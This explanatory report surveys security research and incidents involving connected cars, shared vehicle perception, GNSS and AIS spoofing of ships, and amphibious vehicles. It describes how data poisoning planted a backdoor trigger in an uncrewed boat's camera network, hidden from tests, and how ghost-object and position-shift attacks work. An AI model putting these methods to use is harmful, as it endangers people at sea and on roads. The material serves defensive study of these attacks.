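| Two carmakers, early 2026 | Location, locks, and engine start and stop | Customers in several regions, tested only in the US |
| One carmaker, July 2026 | Locks | Cars in most of the world |
| Kaspersky audit, 2025 | CAN bus, engine and transmission | One carmaker's telematics system |

None of these entries gives a number of vehicles, and some headlines are broader than the evidence supports. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock doors* covers the early 2026 case, in which Shah and Curry tested the complete attack only on US accounts and vehicles. The attack may well have worked elsewhere, because the servers also handled customers in other regions, but this is an inference.

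### Theft, tracking and control of movement

The first four cases in the table mainly concern theft and privacy. An attacker could have found a car and opened it, or followed its owner's movements. These are serious harms, particularly for someone with a violent former partner, but an owner's app does not steer or brake a moving car. In headlines about such cases, "remote control" usually means operating the locks and lights or starting the engine.

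The Kaspersky audit came closer to controlling a car's movement. The auditors found a command that let them load modified firmware onto a car's telematics unit, and from there they reached the CAN bus and then the engine and transmission. Valasek and Miller took broadly the same route in the Jeep. But IT-Online reports only that critical functions could be manipulated, which is weaker evidence than a test in which a moving car responds.

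Carmakers can repair a server much faster than a fleet of cars. Subaru fixed its flaw within 24 hours of the report, and the two carmakers in the early 2026 case needed about two hours, whereas the Jeep flaw led to a recall. To find out whether anyone used a flaw before the repair, the company needs reliable records of who sent which commands.

Basic security would have stopped some of these attacks. IT-Online mentions weak passwords and the lack of a second login step, although an attacker could bypass the second step in the Subaru case. Carmakers can also limit what each account can do and how many cars it can reach, so that an employee who normally looks up 20 cars a day cannot unlock 2,000.

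McManus (2026) reports in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?* that most security engineers in the British car industry expect cars to be more vulnerable to hacking within three years. AI tools may speed up the search for flaws, because much of the work is reading code and testing web requests. The cases above do not show by how much. Measuring this would require comparing researchers with and without such tools on the same vehicle software.

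### Software updates and suppliers

Carmakers increasingly send software updates over the mobile network, which lets them repair flaws without a recall. But an attacker who can send a false update may be able to replace the software that controls the car.

Malware installed during a software update could make sensor attacks much easier. *Survey on Security Attacks in Connected and Autonomous Vehicular Systems* (Hossain, Banik and colleagues, 2023) describes how such malware could alter camera images before they reach the perception software. It could alter lidar points or satellite positions in the same way. The attacker would not need to aim a laser or match a satellite signal, and could produce precise, lasting errors that are hard to create from the roadside.

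Signed updates are the main defence. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key before installing the update. If someone has changed the software, the signature no longer matches. Secure boot repeats this check each time a control unit starts. The car should also refuse to install older versions, since an old update with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

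A proper signature check should have rejected the modified firmware in the Kaspersky audit, unless the auditors had the signing key. An attacker who takes over the maker's signing system can produce updates that every car accepts, so the key needs much stronger protection than an ordinary password.

Suppliers enlarge the attack surface because they write much of a car's software and often have access to the carmaker's systems. The Kaspersky auditors got in through contractors' accounts, so the breach could have happened even if the carmaker's own employees had followed every rule.

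New cars still have such weaknesses. WardsAuto's *Hackers Expose Cyber Threats on Pre-Production BEV* reports that two researchers from the security company PlaxidityX took eight working days to break into an electric car that was about to enter production, as part of the security checks required before launch. A co-author of the study recommended secure boot, better management of login details and stronger protection for the internal network.

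### Remote assistance for driverless fleets

Driverless fleets also connect their cars to remote staff, who help when a car gets stuck. If staff can only answer the car's questions or suggest a path, the car can still check each suggestion against its own sensors. A false suggestion might send it the wrong way or keep it waiting, but should not make it drive into an obstacle it has detected. If staff can steer and brake the car directly, an attacker who takes over the connection may be able to do the same.

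Direct control also makes delays dangerous. At 10 metres per second, a car travels 5 metres before a command with a half-second delay takes effect. The car should therefore reject commands that arrive too late, even if they are genuine.

Blocking the connection is simpler than forging commands. Hubbard's count of Waymo's remote assistance in California works out to about 1,760 stops a day, and a long network failure would probably leave many cars waiting in the road. Operators can reduce this risk by using more than one mobile network and making sure cars can pull over without help. The cases in the table involve connected cars with human drivers, so they are only indirect evidence about the security of these services.

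### What a V2X message proves

A car with V2X radio typically broadcasts its position, speed, heading and braking status ten times a second. These messages can warn a driver that a car hidden by a lorry is braking. Roadside equipment can send traffic-light timings or hazard warnings.

Most cars neither send nor receive V2X messages, so an attack on V2X would affect few vehicles today, but it matters to designers who want cars to rely on these messages. In 2016, the US government began a programme that spent more than $45 million on pilot projects in Wyoming, New York City and Tampa, and other countries have run road trials.

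Hossain and colleagues list V2X attacks including impersonation, replayed messages, false data and floods of useless messages. Digital signatures stop some of them. Each car has a secret key and a certificate, in which a trusted authority confirms that the key belongs to a legitimate participant. The receiver can check that someone with a valid key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. A timestamp in the message exposes replays. AIS messages between ships have no such protection.

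A signed message can still be false. A car's owner can change its software so that it signs a false position, and an unmodified car will also sign one if someone has spoofed its GPS. Signatures also do not stop an attacker from jamming the radio channel.

A receiving car can check whether a message is plausible. A vehicle that reports a speed of 20 metres per second should move 2 metres between messages sent 0.1 seconds apart, and if it reports a position 30 metres ahead in clear view, the receiver's lidar should detect it. But V2X is most useful when the other vehicle is out of sight, and the receiver's sensors cannot confirm the message then.

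The receiver could instead believe whatever most nearby vehicles report, but privacy protection makes it harder to count them. Cars change certificates regularly so that nobody can track them by their messages. A car with several valid certificates at once could pretend to be several vehicles and outvote the honest ones. The authority can withdraw the certificates of a car that sends false data, but this may come too late for the first victims.

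### False data in shared perception

In shared perception, vehicles exchange sensor data as well as their positions, so each can detect objects that another vehicle sees. They can combine raw lidar points, a neural network's features or bounding boxes around detected objects, as with fusion inside a single car.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls one of the participating vehicles. The attacker changes the data before the communication software signs it, so the false data arrives with a valid signature.

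The researchers created a ghost car in raw lidar data by placing a computer model of a car at the chosen spot. They calculated where the attacker's laser pulses would have hit the model and put false points there, so the points were consistent with how a lidar works. They hid a real car by covering it with points from a shape that the detector does not recognise.

When vehicles share features, the attacker calculates changes that raise or lower the detector's confidence at the chosen spot. This requires white-box access to the neural network, but an attacker who takes part in the system already has a copy. In both cases, the attacker prepares the false data from the previous lidar scan so that it is ready for the next one.

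The researchers tested ghost attacks in 300 simulated scenes and removal attacks in 300, with three to five connected vehicles in each scene. They also developed a defence called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD). The table shows how often each attack succeeded and how often CAD detected it.

| Shared data | Attack | Attack succeeded | CAD detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | Ghost | 86.0% | 83.8% |
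| Raw lidar points | Removal | 87.3% | 81.2% |
| Features | Ghost | 90.0% | 83.4% |
| Features | Removal | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| Finished boxes | Ghost | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| Finished boxes | Removal | 0.3% | – |

When vehicles shared finished boxes, attempts to remove an object failed because an honest vehicle still reported it, and one report was enough to keep it. Attempts to add a ghost object succeeded almost every time because one false report was also enough. The either-sensor rule has the same trade-off, with sensors in place of vehicles.

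The success rates for ghosts use a generous standard, counting an attack as successful if the detected box overlapped the chosen spot at all. The average overlap was only 0.55 for raw points and 0.46 for features. The attacks also depend on a good connection. Dropping 10% of the shared data lowered success rates by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The team then recorded lidar, GPS and radio data from three cars at Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan, and used the recordings to test the attack's effect on Baidu's Apollo software. In one scene, a ghost vehicle appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle for the first 45 of 50 frames. Apollo detected the vehicle too late and reported a collision, although no cars physically collided.

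### Comparing maps from several vehicles

With CAD, each vehicle divides the area around it into free, occupied and unknown space and shares the map. A conflict is any area that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied. The software also compares the final list of detected objects with the combined map. A detected car in free space is probably a ghost, while an occupied space on the road with no detected object may contain a hidden one. An attacker can also send a false map, but cannot change the honest vehicles' maps.

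The study's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5% and a false alarm rate below 3%, but the detection rates for individual attacks are only 81% to 84%. In the tests with recorded data, CAD raised an alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car at 60 km/h travels 25 metres in that time, only slightly more than its 20-metre braking distance.

CAD works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the area in question. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim, but coverage would be lower on roads where few cars share data. When a car used only its own map, the detection rate for false objects fell from 80–85% to 70–78%. CAD also cannot always identify which vehicle sent the false data, especially if attackers outnumber honest vehicles.

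### Small shifts that pass the checks

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a way around these checks. The attacker slightly shifts the reported position of a real car instead of inventing or hiding one. CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres, because maps from honest vehicles never match perfectly. A ghost car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers 8.1 square metres, which exceeds this limit. Shifting the reported position of a real car of the same size half a metre sideways makes its box cover only 4.5 × 0.5 = 2.25 square metres of new space, which is below the limit.

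The victim vehicle's tracking and prediction software then enlarges the error. With shifts of up to half a metre per frame, the tracked position was off by about 1.4 metres and the predicted path by about 3 to 5 metres. The vehicle may therefore wrongly predict that a car in the next lane is about to cut in, and brake.

In simulated recordings, the attack brought the predicted distance between the two cars below 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking, in 19% to 50% of cases. In data from real vehicles, this happened in only 7% to 11%. When a simulated car responded to the false data, it braked unnecessarily in 9 of 12 scenes. An attack that hid another car's approach increased the risk of a collision in 4 of 10 scenes. These tests are too small to give reliable rates, but they show that the error can affect how the vehicle moves.

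CAD detected only 5% to 13% of these attacks. The paper's own defence, PoseGuard, focuses on objects that could affect the car's next decision. If the shared data and the car's own sensors disagree about such an object, PoseGuard compares what each vehicle sent about the small area around it. PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated data and about half in real data, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

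PoseGuard works mainly because the attacker has to exaggerate the false features to outweigh those from honest vehicles. Without this exaggeration, PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of attacks on single frames in simulated data, but those attacks also succeeded less often. A car can limit the damage further by prioritising its own sensors for objects they detect clearly and using shared data mainly for areas they cannot cover. This would make it harder to shift or hide a nearby car, but the attacker could still add a fake one behind a lorry.

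## Uncrewed ships, boats and underwater vehicles

Large ships have broadcast their positions over AIS for years, while road vehicles still rarely share theirs. An uncrewed boat can use these broadcasts to keep clear of the ships, and it detects other vessels with radar and cameras. To navigate, it places its GNSS position on an electronic chart of depths, coastlines and buoys, since it has no lane markings to follow and no detailed road map to match its sensor data against.

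The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, defines four levels of autonomy. At the fourth, the vessel is fully autonomous. Most current uncrewed vessels are at the third, with nobody on board and staff controlling the vessel remotely from shore, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2023). An attacker can therefore target the vessel's sensors, its link to shore, or both.

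### What a vessel can authenticate

| Source | What the vessel takes from it | Can the vessel authenticate the data? |
|---|---|---|
| GNSS | Its own position and the time | Only with a newer receiver and a signal that supports it |
| AIS | Other ships' identity, position and course | No |
| Marine radar | Distance and direction of ships, buoys and coastline | No |
| Electronic charts | Depths and hazards | Official chart files carry a digital signature, but the live positions drawn on them do not |
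| Cameras | Appearance and direction of objects | No |
| Sonar | Depth and underwater obstacles | No |
| Acoustic links | Commands, and distances to beacons | In principle, but with little capacity to spare |

A vessel can partly compensate by comparing sources, but several of them depend on GPS. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) notes that GPS also sets ships' clocks and supports their radar equipment. Many ships receive only the original civilian GPS signal, which has no authentication. According to Ginter's *Ships Re-Routed, Ships Run Aground*, a security vendor's blog post, the chart display automatically takes in the GPS position and other ships' AIS broadcasts, and some displays can steer the ship by autopilot along a planned route. A false GPS position can therefore reach the chart, the autopilot and the ship's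 own AIS broadcasts.

### Interference in the Gulf and elsewhere

Much of the real-world evidence of GNSS interference comes from ships. All the ships in the following cases had crews, so the cases are only indirect evidence of how interference would affect an uncrewed vessel.

The shipping analysis firm Windward counted nearly 1,000 ships in the Gulf affected by satellite signal interference in June 2025, during the conflict between Israel and Iran. Marine Link's *With Sat Signal Jamming, Vessel Near Iran Appears to be in Rural* (2025) reports that tracking data showed one tanker in Russian farmland in the morning and in southern Iran that afternoon.

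Interference disrupted about 1,000 ships again in March 2026, after a new war began in the region. In mid-March, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises merchant ships, reported significant jamming and spoofing. By April 12, JMIC described the interference as localised and sporadic, but it increased again in May. Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) describes about 120 ships that appeared in a circle on land near Abu Dhabi. They reported speeds of nearly 50 knots (93 km/h), but their positions did not change.

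Such positions are obviously false, but it is harder to show who sent the signals and why. One expert told Lloyd's List that Iran was probably trying to deny use of the Strait of Hormuz, and that neighbouring countries had turned on anti-drone defences. Many of the affected ships may therefore not have been the intended targets.

Ships have also reported interference far from any war. On January 29, 2026, seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach, California, reported GPS problems (Haley and Goward, 2026, *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*).

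### Groundings and collisions

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea on May 10, 2025. *Spoofing grounding* (Maritime Risk International, 2025) reports that the ship's AIS data showed large jumps before the grounding, including one to a place about 80 kilometres inland. An executive at the tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals had given the crew a wrong position (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). Schuler's article calls this jamming, as news reports often do, but it describes spoofing.

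The ship's operator had not publicly confirmed this explanation, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. There is strong evidence that the ship's reported positions were false, but the claim that they caused the grounding is weaker because it comes from companies that analysed tracking data rather than from an official investigation.

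In a similar case that came to light in March 2025, the bulk carrier Meghna Princess struck an underwater rock near the Russian port of Ust-Luga on December 29, 2024, and remained there for weeks. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Sent Bangladeshi Bulker Aground in Baltic* (2025) cites Bangladeshi reports that blamed jamming. The ship's recorded track also appears to cross land, which suggests spoofing, but interference has not been proved to be the cause in this case either.

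The evidence that GPS interference played a part is weaker still for the collision of two tankers in the Gulf of Oman on June 17, 2025. The Front Eagle turned sharply to the right and hit the Adalynn. Both caught fire, and rescuers evacuated all 24 crew members from the Adalynn. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports active GPS interference in the area at the time. But FreightWaves' *‘Dark fleet’ tanker collision sparks fire near Strait of Hormuz* reports that a UK maritime monitor found no evidence that hostile activity caused the collision, and GPS World gives navigational error as the likely cause. Interference could have contributed to such an error, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

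In July 2026, a tanker reportedly hit a mine in the Strait of Hormuz. RNTF's *Tanker hits mine in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a post by a foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, treats it as certain that interference had degraded the ship's navigation. However, it says the ship may have deliberately left the lane that was supposed to be free of mines, so the link between interference and the explosion is speculative.

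### What a crew adds

People on the bridge can recognise a false position from what they see around them. In June 2025, the supertanker Nissos Nikouria vanished from its own navigation screen, while its managers on shore saw it plotted on a hilltop in Iran. The captain knew immediately that someone was interfering with the signals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Electronic Warfare Crashes Global Shipping’s Navigation Systems* (2025).

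But crews don't always look beyond the display. The Nautical Institute's *One grounding not enough to warrant attention* describes a ship whose chart display had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from course and speed. The display showed a two-degree drift, and the ship gradually moved west of its route. The officer on watch watched only the display and did not notice, even though a radar was also missing its GPS signal. The ship passed a buoy on the wrong side and struck the shoal the buoy marked.

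The article does not mention an attack, but jamming could have the same effect. At 17 knots, the ship's speed before it hit the shoal, a two-degree error puts a ship about 1.1 kilometres off course after an hour.

An uncrewed vessel needs software to make the comparisons this officer failed to make. The software could continuously compare the chart with radar and camera data without getting tired or distracted, but it would detect only the kinds of disagreement its designers prepared it for.

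### False ships on AIS

Many false AIS tracks come from equipment that is working normally. A ship's AIS transmitter takes its position from the GNSS receiver, so if someone spoofs the receiver, the ship broadcasts the false position to everyone nearby. "It’s just chaos on your electronic chart display," Todd Humphreys says in UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A ship outside the spoofer's range still gets its own position right but may display other ships in the wrong places.

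An attacker can also send AIS messages for a ship that does not exist. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) calls AIS spoofing one of the easiest attacks to develop because the protocol has no security. Some crews falsify or switch off their own AIS, for example to evade sanctions or fish illegally.

Suppose an uncrewed boat is travelling at 10 knots when a false ship appears 2 nautical miles ahead, approaching at 10 knots. They would meet in 2 / (10 + 10) = 0.1 hours, or 6 minutes, so the boat's software has to turn or stop the boat. An attacker who places several false ships on one side of the boat might make it turn towards shallow water without spoofing its GNSS receiver.

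The boat can check AIS reports against its radar. If AIS reports a large ship within radar range and there is no echo, the report is probably false. A radar echo without a matching AIS message may well be real, because many small boats have no AIS.

### False radar contacts and altered charts

Radar echoes do not depend on truthful reports from other ships or on those ships' GNSS receivers. An attacker can still transmit false echoes or noise, as with car radar. Marine radar usually has a rotating antenna, so the attacker also has to time a false echo to arrive when the antenna points in the right direction.

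Putting a real object in the water is simpler. Walter and colleagues (2025) give the example of a small buoy placed where false AIS messages report an oil tanker. The radar detects an object there, which seems to confirm the tanker. Software can detect the deception by comparing the size of the echo with the tanker's reported length and width. However, an attacker could enlarge the buoy's echo with a metal reflector of the kind small boats often carry to be more visible on radar.

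On some military missions, a vessel may have to switch off its radar because the transmissions would reveal the vessel's position. Ocean News & Technology's *All Eyes on the Water* recommends cameras for such missions, since they transmit nothing and do not rely on other ships' broadcasts. The article promotes a camera product but acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and extreme seas reduce the cameras' performance.

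An attacker who gets into a ship's computers could add contacts to the radar picture, change depths on the chart or alter the planned route without imitating radio signals. A signature on the original chart file would not reveal changes that malware later makes to the display.

Reports in 2025 claimed that a teenager had hacked ships' chart displays and diverted tankers in the Mediterranean. Ginter thinks it more plausible that the teenager broke into a route-planning system on shore, but no details of an investigation were public. In September 2026, US officials confirmed that they were investigating an apparent cyberattack on at least one tanker bound for the United States, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG and FBI Investigate Cyberattacks on US-Bound Tankers*. RNTF's *Two US-bound ships hacked* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard and the FBI boarded two ships, but a break-in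 alone would not show that the attackers could steer a ship.

Uncrewed vehicles also receive their routes as files. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh (2026), in *SoK: The Cyber Attack Surface of Unmanned Vehicles (UxVs)*, point out that operators often load these files through the same connections that technicians use for maintenance. If the vehicle does not check the file's signature, someone with access to a maintenance laptop could change its route before it leaves port.

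### Jamming and spoofing under water

Radio waves and light fade quickly in water, so underwater vehicles communicate over long distances by sound. They can also use sound to find their position. A vehicle sends a pulse to a beacon, which replies after a fixed delay:

distance = speed of sound × (time until reply − beacon's delay) / 2

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. If an attacker's false reply arrives a tenth of a second before the real one, the beacon seems 75 metres closer than it is. Several such errors would make the vehicle miscalculate its position, much as false satellite signals would for a car.

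The attacker could also record a genuine command, such as an order to surface, and play it back later. As with road vehicles, a counter or timestamp in the message lets the receiver detect the replay. Sonar used to detect obstacles has the same basic weaknesses as a car's parking sensors.

Authentication is harder under water because the links are slow. On a link that carries 100 bits per second, a 128-bit authentication code adds 1.3 seconds to every message. If the sender is 3 kilometres away, a question and its answer take another 4 seconds to travel. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh report that groups of vehicles on such links still have no accepted authentication scheme.

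A vehicle can instead look for signs of interference. Jamming raises background noise and reduces the number of messages that get through, and a false signal may have the wrong delay or Doppler shift (the change in pitch that movement causes). The software has to learn what is normal for each mission, since ships' engines and bad weather also make noise. Underwater vehicles have long used fibre-optic cables, which avoid the need for an acoustic link but limit how far the vehicles can go.

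There is little research on how well these attacks work at sea. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's survey covers 1,899 studies, the vast majority of them about drones. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh found fewer studies of acoustic security than they would expect, given how much underwater vehicles depend on sound. They checked the full text of only 16 studies when deciding what to include, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers study than of how often an attack succeeds.

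### Shore links, satellite links and capture

A boat beyond the horizon usually communicates with its operators by satellite. Attackers can jam this link, take over a session if its authentication is weak, or break into the boat's satellite modem. Close to shore, the boat may use a mobile network or direct radio instead. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh's survey cites a field demonstration by Solnør and colleagues (2022) of how to hijack uncrewed boats.

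Operators add a second communication link so that the vehicle can keep working if the first fails. An attacker can exploit this by jamming the more secure link, so that the vehicle switches to one with weaker authentication or none. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh call this the redundancy paradox. In one example, the attacker jams a 5G network to force a vehicle onto a satellite link, then degrades that link until the delays trigger the vehicle's fail-safe response.

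The vehicle should therefore check that the new link is authenticated before it accepts commands, and record why it switched. The check prevents an attacker from gaining control through the weaker link, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can jam both links from cutting the vehicle off.

An attacker may also be able to tow an uncrewed boat away, since nobody is on board to resist. The attacker could then copy its encryption keys, study its radio settings and use them to impersonate it or attack other boats in the fleet. If the operators recover the boat, software altered by the attacker could infect their computers when they download its data. Operators should cancel a missing vehicle's keys immediately and keep a recovered vehicle off their network until they have checked it.

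### When the camera takes over from the operator

Jamming a vessel's communication link can also force it to rely on its weakest sensor. In a 2023 exercise, Walter and colleagues acted as attackers, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses in the AI of the Bauza, the University of Plymouth's uncrewed boat. Staff on shore normally control the boat over the Starlink satellite network. If the connection drops, an AI system takes over, using a camera at the front. If the camera image shows no objects, the boat continues its mission. Otherwise, it stops and waits for a connection.

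In the most serious attack, the researchers poisoned the AI by altering the images used to train it. They wrote malware to make these changes and delivered it through a USB device that imitated a keyboard. Most of the antivirus programs they tried did not detect the malware. The altered images taught the neural network not to recognise a vessel when a brightly coloured pattern was visible on it. Because the malware also altered the images used to test the network, ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

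At sea, the boat behaved normally until the pattern came into view, then hit the vessel carrying the pattern. For safety, the researchers ran high-risk tests on a much smaller boat with the same AI and controlled the throttle manually. Large, bright patterns worked from further away. Salt and water on the camera housing made the attack less reliable. The paper does not report how many runs succeeded.

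The researchers also hid a vessel from the AI without poisoning it, by adding a calculated patch to the camera image. They consider patches one of the most likely threats because an attacker could place one near the boat. But this result is weaker evidence than the collision at sea, because they added the patch digitally and the network had recognised the unaltered vessel with a confidence of only 0.57.

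An attacker who jams the satellite link could choose when the camera takes over. The attacker could also exploit the boat's cautious rule, which then makes it stop for any object in view and could make it easier to capture. The researchers did not test either possibility with jamming. They recommend adding other kinds of sensors, which they tried in their next study.

### Comparing radar, AIS and camera contacts

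The 2025 study used recordings of the Bauza's camera, radar and AIS displays. A separate neural network examined each one and gave every contact, meaning every detected object, a confidence score from 0 to 1. The system then made three checks:

- whether other sources also show the contact
- whether the positions agree
- whether the size reported over AIS fits the radar echo

Each check raises the score by a fixed amount if the contact passes and lowers it if the contact fails, but the score stays between 0 and 1. If the amount is 0.3, a false ship that starts at 0.7 and fails all three checks drops to 0.4, then 0.1, then 0.

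"Loss" in this study has nothing to do with lost ships or money. It measures how far the confidence scores are from the truth, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one:

loss = average of (confidence − truth)²

A confidence of 0.7 in a false ship therefore gives a loss of 0.49. The table compares the loss with and without the three checks.

| Test | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | Reduction |
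|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | 0.121 | 29% |
| Small calculated changes to the displays | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% |
| Patches in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% |

The checks worked perfectly when a false contact appeared in only one source. They were much less effective against attacks on several sources, and the paper's figure of "up to 100%" for spoofing applies only to a single false contact. With three false contacts, the checks lowered the system's average confidence in them only from 0.80 to 0.69, probably because some false AIS and radar contacts matched one another.

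After the 35% reduction, the average confidence in objects that did not exist was still 0.54. Compressing the images worked better against this attack, with a loss of 0.195, but compression can erase small or distant vessels and does nothing against false AIS messages.

All the attacks in the study added false contacts, so the results do not show whether the system would detect a ship hidden by an attack. The checks may also make some real boats harder to detect. A kayak has no AIS and may produce almost no radar echo, so the system could treat it like a patch in the camera image. In the test without an attack, the average loss fell but the errors varied more, which suggests that the checks lowered the scores of some real contacts.

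The researchers added the false contacts to recorded displays instead of transmitting radio signals, and the system only showed its scores to an operator. The study therefore does not measure whether a boat would avoid a collision. It also leaves out attacks that flood the system with contacts to overload it.

The researchers also did not falsify the boat's own GNSS position. Radar measures where a ship is relative to the boat, whereas AIS gives the ship's position on the chart. If spoofing moved the boat's calculated position by 500 metres, every genuine AIS contact would appear 500 metres from its radar echo and could fail the position check. A system that compared the contacts could detect the spoofing from their common shift, but one that checked each contact separately might treat every genuine one as suspect.

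## Amphibious vehicles and the passage between water and land

A vehicle driving out of the water onto a beach has only a few metres in which to change how it senses and steers. No published experiment appears to have attacked an amphibious vehicle. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh sort the studies in their survey into aerial, ground, surface and underwater vehicles, with no amphibious class. Any special weakness at the shore therefore has to be inferred from vehicle designs and from measurements made without an attacker.

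### Swimmers, crawlers and boats that carry robots

IEEE's *Amphibious robots* limits the term to robots that cross between land and water without human help or a change of hardware. Some engineers use "amphibious" for vehicles that drive and fly, as in the 2022 review *Intelligent Amphibious Ground-Aerial Vehicles*.

IEEE Spectrum's *Small Japanese Town to Test First Autonomous Amphibious Bus* describes plans from 2020 to automate a 40-seat amphibious tourist bus on the reservoir behind Japan's Yanba Dam. The bus was to use Autoware, the open-source software that Sato and colleagues attacked with a ghost wall. It needed to recognise where to enter and leave the water, and to steer precisely enough to avoid damage from underwater guardrails.

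A crawler drives along the seabed, through the surf and up the beach, so it never has to switch from floating to driving. The crawler in Marine Technology News' *Seafloor Crawlers* navigates with a gyroscope, an IMU and sensors that count the turns of its drive shafts. It uses GPS only as a cross-check when it surfaces. According to Marine Technology News' *Robotic Surf Crawler*, the inertial system of a larger model, the Sea Ox, was 3.38 metres out after a mission of 2,813 metres with 44 turns. GPS spoofing would have little effect on such a vehicle while it is under water.

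A boat can also carry a separate robot ashore. Ukraine's 123rd Separate Territorial Defence Brigade announced such a landing on the Russian-occupied Kinburn Spit in July 2026. *World-first* (Gosavi, 2026) reports that the brigade remotely guided a naval drone across the Black Sea, and that the drone then released a ground robot armed with a machine gun. *Ucrânia faz história com primeiro ataque anfíbio realizado apenas por drones* (Laranjeira, 2026) reports that the landing was presented as the first known amphibious operation in war using only uncrewed systems.

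In Virginia Tech's *Autonomous warfare moves to the water*, the engineer Mingi Jeong points out that the unusual part was that the boat delivered a different type of robot for the next task. Neither machine had to switch between water and land modes, so an attacker could not exploit that switch. However, if the ground robot takes its starting position from the boat, it also inherits any error in that position.

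### The Navy's Quadski design

The most detailed public design for an autonomous amphibious vehicle is a US Navy project, described in *Preliminary Design of an Autonomous Amphibious System* (Kogut, Bruch and colleagues, 2016). The team chose the Gibbs Quadski XL, a commercial amphibious quad bike, as a cheap stand-in for the Marine Corps' 29-ton assault vehicle. The Quadski reaches 45 miles per hour (72 km/h) on land and on water, while the assault vehicle reaches only 7 knots (13 km/h) in the water.

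The engineers already had software for driving on land and for steering boats, but they knew of little work demonstrating autonomous passage between water and land. They call this passage the riskiest and most complex part of an amphibious vehicle's navigation.

In their design, the Mode Controller manages the passage between water and land. The localisation and perception software supplies it with the vehicle's position and whether the vehicle is on land or water. If the planned route crosses a known transition zone, the controller determines when to lower the wheels, when to switch from the water jet to the wheels, and which speed sensor to use.

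Three Kalman filters estimate the vehicle's smooth local motion, its global position and the depth of the water. The depth filter combines sonar readings with the charted depth at the vehicle's estimated position. The document is a plan and gives no results from autonomous landings. The engineers expected to make their first attempts only in glassy water.

### Lidar over water and spray

When a vehicle like the Quadski approaches a beach through surf, its lidar has little to measure at first because water returns very few points. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) warns that software therefore cannot safely treat a missing return as open water. Programs that first look for the ground, as many road systems do, also have difficulty.

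Closer to shore, lidar can pick up the waves themselves. In *Continuous and Differentiable Neural Network Representations of the Surfzone Sea-Surface* (2026), a lidar on a drone hovering off the California coast measured the crests of breaking waves. It also recorded occasional isolated points above the surface, which were probably spray. Software made for roads might treat the crests or the spray as obstacles.

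Lidar is also less useful for finding the vehicle's position. Benham and Mangelson (2026), in *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint*, tested this on recordings covering nearly 5 kilometres at three places in Hawaii. They compared ordinary scan matching with a version that uses the water surface as a level reference and another that also matches the shoreline to a map made from satellite images. The table gives the horizontal position error (root mean square).

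| Place | Scan matching only | With water surface | With water surface and shoreline map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makali'i Point (open water) | 40.3 m | 24.8 m | 7.2 m |
| Kāne'ohe Bay (open water) | 22.4 m | 20.4 m | 8.1 m |
| 'Anahulu River (sheltered) | 4.8 m | 16.5 m | 4.5 m |

Calm water made the river result worse because it acted as a mirror, so the lidar recorded objects on the bank a second time, below the surface. These false points distorted the software's estimate of where the water was. The filter could not reject them because, within a single scan, they looked as consistent as real points on the shore.

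Benham and Mangelson conclude that in open water, the shortage of points on the shore matters more than false points from reflections. When they removed all points that did not lie on land, the total error of ordinary scan matching fell from 5.1 to 2.8 metres on the river but rose from 42 to 70 metres at Makali'i Point. The comparison is imperfect because their method also discarded land outside the cameras' view.

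Even a good map may not match the shore, because the level of the Yanba reservoir can change by as much as 30 metres, which changes the view in every direction. In the middle of the lake, the lidar has nothing around it to measure. The bus's designers therefore planned to add precise satellite positioning and a gyroscope.

### Radar, wheels and satellite signals

Tests with the radar and camera recordings in *WaterScenes* (2023) show that radar keeps its bad-weather advantage on the water. However, it produces a coarser picture than lidar. *Cost-Effective Radar Sensors for Field-Based Water Level Monitoring with Sub-Centimeter Accuracy* (2026) notes that waves, ripples and floating debris also disturb the readings. Some systems that combine radar and cameras therefore delete radar points they attribute to the water, according to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted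 Visibility* (2026). The Quadski design has no radar, so only its lidar and stereo camera can detect obstacles above the water.

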